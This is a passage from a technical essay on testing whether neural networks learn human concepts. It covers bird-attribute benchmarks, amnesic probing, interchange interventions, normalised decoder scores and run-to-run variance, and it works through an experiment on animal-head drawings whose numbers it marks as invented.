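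An ordinary test set hides the problem because it has the same correlations as the training set. In CUB, 119 pairs of concepts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, have a correlation above 0.6. Networks were less accurate on photographs that showed only one concept from a strongly correlated pair. Heidemann and colleagues also edited images of German traffic signs that contained the digits 1 and 2. Erasing the 1 barely changed the prediction for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both.

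Raman and colleagues found that concept predictions became more stable when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. However, they reduced the number of combinations by leaving out images, so some of the effect may come from the amount of data.

### Blue jays with yellow crowns

The most direct test of new combinations uses birds that differ from their species in a single attribute. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made pictures of such birds with an image generator. When they asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator drew an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two pictures at once from the same starting noise, one from the blue jay prompt and one of a bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging so that the pictures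 could diverge, then kept only the blue jay.

They made 500 pictures of each combination, used a vision-language model to check for the new attribute, and kept the best 50. People then checked a sample and removed unreliable attributes and combinations. The benchmark has 38,400 pictures covering 33 species and 768 combinations. Every attribute already appears in CUB and only the combinations are new, so this is an easier test than the withheld clusters in brain decoding.

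Bader and colleagues report how often a model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly omits the old one. The table restates the second score as how often the model still reports the old attribute.

| Model and labels | New attribute reported (%) | Old attribute still reported (%) | Accuracy on CUB, same attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, species labels | 40.8 | 48.4 | 95.9 |
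| Joint bottleneck, species labels | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.1 |
| Concept embedding, species labels | 45.7 | 12.8 | 77.9 |
| Independent bottleneck, photograph labels | 32.8 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| Joint bottleneck, photograph labels | 27.1 | 32.9 | 83.4 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that rarely reports any attribute will score below 50 even if it responds to the picture. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. The two bottleneck models trained on species labels were more likely to report the blue crown that had been removed than the yellow one in the picture, which is strong evidence that they were relying on the species. Training on labels for individual photographs brought the two rates closer together, but the models still weren't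 good at detecting the new attribute.

A later test did not reproduce the result that made the concept embedding model look like an exception. In 2026, Alshami and colleagues tested six supervised models on the same benchmark. All six reported the old attribute more often (39 to 50 percent of the time) than the new one (28 to 34 percent), so these later models were no improvement. Their concept embedding model reported the old attribute 48 percent of the time and the new one 33 percent.

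The errors favour the species' usual attribute, which the unfamiliar style of the generated pictures wouldn't explain. The networks had trained on photographs, so the style might make them less accurate in general. But people could read the attributes easily, and a separate bird classifier recognised all 33 species in ordinary generated pictures. Scoring the same networks on generated birds with no altered attribute would help settle whether the style contributed to the errors.

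General vision-language models did respond to the new attributes, although they hadn't been trained on CUB's concept labels. When they had to choose among the options for one attribute, such as crown colour, the best model picked the new one 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for chance and 92.4 percent for people. Choosing from a list is a different task from giving yes-or-no scores, so these figures don't show that the general models recognise the attributes better than the supervised models do.

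### Does the class decision use the concept?

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has to choose the class from its concept scores. It may still use them wrongly, because the scores can leak information about the class.

Concept embedding models pass on vectors as well as concept scores, and their predictions can depend very little on the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts, the model's class prediction changed in 19.4 percent of cases, although its concept scores hardly moved and so explained almost nothing about the change. Alshami and colleagues removed concepts from several models, starting with those that mattered most to the correct class. Concept embedding models lost accuracy most slowly on all three datasets, which suggests that class information was spread across many concepts' vectors.

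Most networks have no named scores to remove. Amnesic probing removes a concept from the features instead, and tests whether the network's answers get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). The steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the features.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the features $h$ become

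$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w .$$

3. Train a new probe on the altered features and remove its direction too. Repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing.
4. Pass the altered features through the rest of the network and measure its performance.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions.

For example, with $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, the product $w\cdot h$ is 2 and the altered features are $(0.8,-0.6)$. The probe's output on the altered features is zero whatever the original features were.

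Elazar and colleagues applied this to the language model BERT. Removing information about parts of speech made BERT much worse at predicting words, and did more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although a probe could read that information well. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds.

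Amnesic probing can underestimate or overestimate how much a network relies on a concept. It can underestimate because it removes only what a linear probe can read, so the network may still use the concept in another form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that when one pathway to an answer is disabled, another can compensate. It can overestimate because removing a concept can also remove whatever is correlated with it. In Wang and Zhu's mammals, only horses and cows have hooves, so removing "hooves" would also remove much of the information about class. The network would then classify badly even if it had never used hooves to classify.

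### Swapping a concept between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a concept's value instead of deleting it. The experimenter starts with a hypothesis about the steps in a network's computation, then replaces the part of the features that supposedly encodes one step with the same part computed from another input. The hypothesis predicts what the network should output after the swap.

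Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, a language model they asked whether a price lay between two limits. They hypothesized that Alpaca separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Suppose the limits are $2 and $3. A price of $1 fails the first check and passes the second, so the answer is "no". A price of $2.50 passes both. If the hypothesis is right, copying the result of the first check from the $2.50 case into the $1 case should make Alpaca answer "yes", because both checks are now positive. They found parts of Alpaca's activations where such swaps usually had the predicted effect.

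This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the answer changes in a specific way. But nothing labels which part of the activations represents a check such as "above the lower limit", so Wu and colleagues had to learn a rotation that put each check in its own place. The freedom allowed to this mapping matters as much as the strength of a decoder.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted choice of mapping makes it possible to match any network to any algorithm. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights passed every interchange test on a task they couldn't do. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

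This can happen in the price example because a random network still has different activations for different prices and limits, and some activations lead it to output "yes" and others "no". A flexible enough mapping can extract the price and the limits from the activation, do both comparisons itself and store the results in separate places. After the swap, it only has to convert the new combination into some activation that produces a "yes", so every prediction is correct even though the mapping did all the comparing.

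A mapping like this is effectively a strong decoder, so the same precautions apply. An experimenter can run the test on random networks and repeat it with mappings of different sizes, as Sutter and colleagues did. But a network may store a concept in a form that a rotation can't isolate, so it may still use the concept even if a swap fails with a simple mapping.

### What kind of supervision teaches a concept

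The results on birds are the best evidence that concept supervision doesn't guarantee concept learning. Networks can reach 96 percent concept accuracy on CUB and still predict a crown colour that isn't in the picture. But much of that supervision didn't distinguish the concept from the species. Where the training data did make the distinction, as with Raman's squares and triangles or Yan's disturbed images, supervised networks could pass such tests. What they learn seems to depend on which shortcuts the labels allow.

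This moderately supports Wang and Zhu's approach. TCNL's part pictures come from the individual photographs, so a network can't produce the right picture of a head just by classifying the animal as a cow and drawing a typical cow's head. In this respect, the pictures are closer to Yan's regions than to CUB's species labels. But Yan's results also show that a network can learn where a part is while its score still depends on the rest of the animal, and TCNL's training doesn't penalise that dependence.

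This is easier to check in TCNL than in most networks because its extractors are separate, so an experimenter can swap the head features of two photographs without learning any mapping. The swap alone wouldn't be enough, because the head extractor could encode the whole animal and the body might be what changed the classification. The experimenter should first alter the photograph itself, for example by putting another cow's head on the same body. If the head features change a great deal and the torso features hardly at all, the extractors have separated the two parts. An extractor that had merely learned to preserve detail for the mapper would fail this test, since the new head would change its torso features too. Running the same test on the network trained without concept supervision would show whether the supervision was responsible for the separation.

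## A complete experiment, worked through with numbers

Wang and Zhu compared one network trained with concept supervision to one trained without it. Practice at drawing, memorisation or luck could therefore explain the difference in their results. A better experiment adds a network to test each of these explanations and repeats the training. The example below redesigns their experiment in this way, using drawings of animals' heads. Its numbers are invented, and results from real studies are identified by author or title.

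### Five networks, and one decoder without a network

The experimenter collects photographs of 40 species, with a head, torso, leg and shape picture for each photograph, and sets eight species aside. She then builds five networks with TCNL's architecture and trains four of them on the remaining 32 species.

| Network | Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | What random weights pass on |
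| Labels only | Species labels | What classification alone teaches |
| Whole-image | Species labels, and every concept extractor learns to redraw the whole photograph | Practice at drawing, without concepts |
| Swapped parts | Species labels, and part pictures from another photograph of the same species | Exposure to part pictures that don't match the photograph |
| True parts | Species labels, and the photograph's own part pictures | Nothing: this is the network under study |

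The whole-image network addresses the main weakness of the original contrast. Its extractors learn to keep detail that a decoder can use, but nothing in their training marks where the head is. The swapped-parts network receives the same part pictures as the true-parts network, but each photograph gets a new partner on every pass through the training set. The network therefore can't memorise the pairs, and it minimises squared error by drawing the average head for the species.

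Everything else should match. The three networks that learn to draw take the same number of training steps and give the drawing loss the same weight. Within one run, all five start from the same random weights.

There is good reason to expect the tasks a network trains on to affect how well a decoder can reconstruct images from it. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compares SigLIP, a vision network that learned only to match images with captions, with SigLIP 2, which also trained on tasks such as writing captions and predicting masked parts of the image. New decoders reconstructed photographs better from SigLIP 2 at every resolution.

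After training, the experimenter discards the old decoders and freezes the networks. For each network, she trains a small decoder (a linear map) and a large one (several convolutional layers) on new photographs of the 32 familiar species. She needs a second set of photographs to choose the decoders' settings and a third for the final test. All photographs of the same animal must go into the same set. She also trains both sizes of decoder directly on raw pixels.

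Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, used a similar design for embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to represent pictures. They froze seven embedding networks and trained a new language model on each to answer questions about a picture from its vector. All seven decoders were trained with the same recipe, which was settled on a development set before the test set was scored. In a preliminary comparison, training all of the decoder's weights gave a score of 57, while training only a small set of added weights gave 38. Nearly tripling the size of the decoder added only about two points. Poor training can therefore make a decoder miss more of the information in a vector than small size does.

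### A score between floor and ceiling

An error of 60 means little without a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, the experimenter trains a decoder on features from randomly chosen photographs, so that they carry no information about the target. Its error is 300. For the ceiling, she gives the decoder the annotated head picture itself, compressed to the same number of values as the features. Its error is 40, because even a perfect signal loses something on the way through the decoder. The normalised score is

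$$S = \frac{\text{floor error} - \text{observed error}}{\text{floor error} - \text{ceiling error}} .$$

A score of 0 means the decoder did no better than one given no useful signal, and 1 means it did as well as one given a perfect signal. Blank background largely cancels out. If nine tenths of every picture is blank and every decoder gets that part right, all three errors shrink tenfold and $S$ stays the same.

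*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes the same score for probes and shows how much the floor can change the interpretation of a published result. Probes had predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple classifier given only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world did better relative to their floor. The letters in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the range above that.

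The benchmark by Li and colleagues gives a rough example for pictures. One embedding network scored 32.9, shuffled embeddings scored 21.1, and a model given the original image scored 84.3. That makes $S$ about 0.19, although the ceiling of 84.3 comes from a different model than the decoder that read the embeddings.

The score has three weaknesses:

- **It depends on the choice of floor.** If the floor decoder also received the name of the species, its error might be 200. An observed error of 150 would then give an $S$ of 0.31 instead of 0.58. Garg advises choosing the floor before looking at any scores, and reporting several floors where no single one is obviously right.
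- **Careless reference points inflate it.** If the experimenter trained the ceiling decoder badly and got an error of 55 instead of 40, an observed error of 60 would score 0.98 instead of 0.92.
- **It becomes unstable when floor and ceiling are close.** For a photograph with a floor of 45 and a ceiling of 40, an error of 60 gives an $S$ of −3. The experimenter should therefore average the errors over all photographs before calculating $S$. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns of the same problem with a similar percentage, and uses a ranking measure for its main results instead.

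### Familiar species

With the large decoder, new photographs of the 32 familiar species give these results for heads:

| Input to the large decoder | Error | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 140 | 0.62 |
| Labels only | 150 | 0.58 |
| Swapped parts | 145 | 0.60 |
| Raw pixels | 75 | 0.87 |
| Whole-image | 70 | 0.88 |
| True parts | 60 | 0.92 |

The error falls from 150 for the labels-only network to 60 for the true-parts network. Drawing practice alone can produce 80 of those 90 points, because the whole-image network reaches 70 without any supervision on heads. Concept supervision adds the other 10, or about 0.04 on the normalised scale. The raw-pixel decoder does nearly as well, so the large decoder can find the heads of familiar species by itself. An experimenter who had trained only the labels-only and true-parts networks might have credited the whole drop to concept supervision.

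The untrained network beats the labels-only network, as He and colleagues found for whole photographs, because it keeps detail that training for classification discards.

The whole-image network already scores so close to the ceiling that a better network can gain little, so the gain of 0.04 doesn't measure how much the true-parts network has learned about heads. The small decoder leaves more room for improvement, but it needs its own floor and ceiling. Suppose these are errors of 300 and 60, and the small decoder's error is 180 with the whole-image network and 84 with the true-parts network. The scores are then 0.50 and 0.90. Both networks have kept the information, but only the true-parts network has put it in a form that a linear map can use.

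*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) describes a real gap that shrank in the same way. In a small simulated world, an agent with memory found a red ball more often than an agent without memory, by 25 percentage points. It did better in 29 of 30 paired training runs and tied in the other. But each attempt ended after 32 steps, and only the agent with memory could count them. When a memoryless agent of the same size received the step number as an input, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps. More runs of the original comparison would only have increased confidence in the wrong explanation.

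### New species

The experimenter now tests the same decoders on the eight species she set aside. Neither the networks nor the decoders have trained on these species, and the networks started from random weights, so no earlier training could have included them. The new species shouldn't have close relatives among the familiar ones, since a zebra is a weak test for a decoder trained on horses. For simplicity, the example keeps the floor at 300 and the ceiling at 40.

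| Input to the large decoder | Error | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 235 | 0.25 |
| Labels only | 220 | 0.31 |
| Swapped parts | 225 | 0.29 |
| Raw pixels | 215 | 0.33 |
| Whole-image | 210 | 0.35 |
| True parts | 95 | 0.79 |

The true-parts network now leads the whole-image network by 0.44, which does favour concept knowledge.

The two results are compatible because there are two ways to get a good drawing of a head. The network can separate the head from the rest of the animal, or it can pass on a detailed description of the whole animal and leave the decoder to pick out the head. The decoders trained on the heads of the 32 familiar species, so leaving the job to the decoder works almost as well on those species, but much less well on an anteater. A decoder that has learned to find the heads of horses and cats may draw only the tip of the anteater's snout, or include a shoulder.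 If the network's head extractor has already isolated the anteater's head, the decoder only has to turn those features into pixels.

A defender of the whole-image network could object that its features may lose detail on unfamiliar animals. To check this, the experimenter trains another decoder to redraw whole photographs of familiar species from the whole-image network's features, then tests it on the anteater. If it redraws the anteater well, the features kept the detail and the difficulty is in finding the head.

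A real experiment also has to measure the floor and ceiling again for the new species. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data became less informative, a probe's $R^2$ for an important intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The raw drop alone would have suggested that the networks' representations had deteriorated. In the animal example, a floor of 350 and a ceiling of 80 would change the two scores to 0.52 and 0.94. The gap would be about as large as before, so the conclusion doesn't depend on keeping the reference points fixed.

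### Training runs as the unit of analysis

So far, each error could have come from a single network. If the experimenter trained the same network again from different random weights, the error would change. She therefore repeats the whole experiment ten times, with new starting weights each time, and calculates the difference between the whole-image and true-parts networks within each run. For familiar species, the ten differences in error are

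$$22,\ 3,\ 14,\ -2,\ 9,\ 18,\ 6,\ 11,\ 1,\ 18 .$$

Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 8.0. The 95 percent interval for the mean is $10 \pm 2.26 \times 8.0/\sqrt{10}$, or about 4 to 16, which is 0.02 to 0.06 in $S$.

An interval based only on variation between photographs would have been badly misleading, because it is correct only for the pair of networks tested, not for the training method. If the difference varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 45 points, the interval for a single run with 1,000 test photographs extends 2.8 points either way. An experimenter who had done only the first run would have reported a gain of 19 to 25 points, and one who had done only the fourth would have reported an interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1.

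More photographs don't solve this. Leaving aside photographs that favour the same network in every run, the variance of the mean difference over $R$ runs and $M$ photographs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2}{R\,M} .$$

With one run, using 10,000 photographs instead of 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 8.0 to 7.9. Ten runs with 1,000 photographs lower it to 2.5, so adding runs helps much more than adding photographs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reached the same conclusion in simulations of medical imaging studies. If retraining shifts a score by about one percentage point, a one-point advantage is unreliable however large the test set is.

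A few runs can also make a result look more stable than it is. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how well the DNA positions that mattered most to a network matched known binding sites. For one protein, the first three training runs scored 0.49, 0.48 and 0.49. The next two scored 0.32 and 0.27, although the networks classified DNA about equally well. For another protein, the interval from a single run extended 0.019 either way, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.066.

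The comparison of SigLIP with SigLIP 2 uses 1,000 photographs and one released network per training method at each resolution. Some of its p-values are below $10^{-100}$, so these networks clearly differ, but the p-values can't show how much the difference would change if someone trained both again.

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that matters. Reveron-Fonseca uses a standard formula for detecting a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five:

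$$R = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

With a standard deviation of 8, a difference of 10 takes 6 runs and a difference of 5 takes 21. If the experimenter can't pair the runs, she can check whether the two networks' scores overlap at all. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, prove that if two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs don't really differ, their scores fall in separate ranges with a probability of at most

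$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!} .$$

This is 10 percent for three runs each and about 3 percent for four.

Training several decoders on one frozen network doesn't count as several runs, because averaging over them removes some of the decoder's own randomness but the network stays the same. Ten runs of this design require 50 networks, which is feasible if they are small. Reveron-Fonseca did 188 training runs on a laptop.

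Suppose the ten differences in error on the eight new species average 115 with a standard deviation of 30. The interval is then 94 to 136, or 0.36 to 0.52 in $S$. This interval applies only to these eight species. A claim about new species in general depends on how many are tested, and more runs can't make up for testing too few. The experimenter should report each species separately. If the true-parts network does better on all eight, a sign test gives a p-value of $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.008.

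### What to decide before scoring

Before scoring the test photographs, the experimenter should write down the main measure, the decoder sizes, the main comparison and the smallest difference that would count as support. Suppose she chooses the MSE over the whole head picture, the large decoder, the comparison of true parts with whole-image, and a difference of 0.10 in $S$. The gain on familiar species (0.02 to 0.06) is real but too small to support the claim, while the gain on new species (0.36 to 0.52) is large enough.

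Reveron-Fonseca's study shows why the threshold matters. The plan required an advantage of at least 15 points over the memoryless agent with the step number. The advantage was 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. It was probably not zero, but it fell short of the threshold, so Reveron-Fonseca reported the claim as unsupported. Run-to-run variation can help set a threshold. *Nanopath* (2026), a study of networks for microscope images of tissue, found a standard deviation of about 0.0017 between repeated runs and counts only improvements above 0.004 as reliable.

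You still have to choose an error measure after normalising. *Persistence Floors* (2026), which evaluates models that predict how a scene will change, proves that any constant rescaling of the error cancels when a model's error is compared with the error from copying the last frame. $S$ has the same property, so it doesn't matter whether pixels run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. But averaging over neighbouring pixels before measuring the error can change $S$, because it changes which mistakes count.

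Picking the best run for each kind of network can also mislead. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checked whether networks that did unusually well on one test set also did well on a second. The correlation between results on the two sets was never below 0.966 for handwritten digits, but it was as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars, which means that much of the apparent quality there was luck.

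The same rule applies to the pictures in the paper, since choosing the best ones would bring back the selection problem from brain decoding. Before training, the experimenter randomly selects 12 photographs of familiar species and 12 of new species. For each photograph, she then prints the drawings from all five networks and the raw-pixel decoder, using the run with the median score. Another acceptable rule, which He and colleagues followed in some of their figures, is to show the outputs whose SSIM is closest to the average.

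### From results to conclusions

In this table, "better" means better by at least the chosen threshold, with an interval over training runs that excludes zero.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| True parts is no better than untrained on any species | There is no evidence that training helped |
| True parts is better than labels only, but no better than whole-image on any species | Drawing practice is enough to explain the gain |
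| True parts and swapped parts do equally well, and both are better than labels only | The match between photograph and part picture doesn't explain the gain |
| True parts is better than whole-image with the small decoder only | Supervision made the information easier to extract |
| True parts is better than all the others on familiar species, but not on new ones | The network learned about the heads of the training species, and there is no evidence of a general concept |
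| True parts is better than all the others on new species, whatever happens on familiar ones | Supervision taught the network something about heads that carries over to new species |
| Labels only and true parts do equally well on new species, and both are better than the rest | Classification alone can teach the concept |
| Floor and ceiling are close together, or the intervals are wider than the threshold | No conclusion |

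The invented results fit the sixth row. None of these patterns shows that the network uses the head to classify the animal. Showing that requires the tests that don't use a decoder.

### A checklist for published claims

Good advice is easier to give than to follow. Han and Kim reanalysed a paper whose guidelines call for comparing importance scores with a random baseline, and found that the paper reported its own overlap scores without one. A reader can check a claim that a network has learned a concept with these questions:

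1. Did another network get the same practice at producing the output, without the concept?
2. Did the researchers freeze the networks and train new decoders, equally well, on separate images?
3. What are the floor and the ceiling, and how did the researchers measure them?
4. How well does the decoder do with the raw input, or with only the class?
5. How many times did the researchers train each network, and do the intervals cover those runs?
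6. Did they choose the measure, the decoder and the smallest important difference before scoring?
7. Does the advantage survive on cases that neither the network nor the decoder trained on?
8. How did they choose the examples in the figures?
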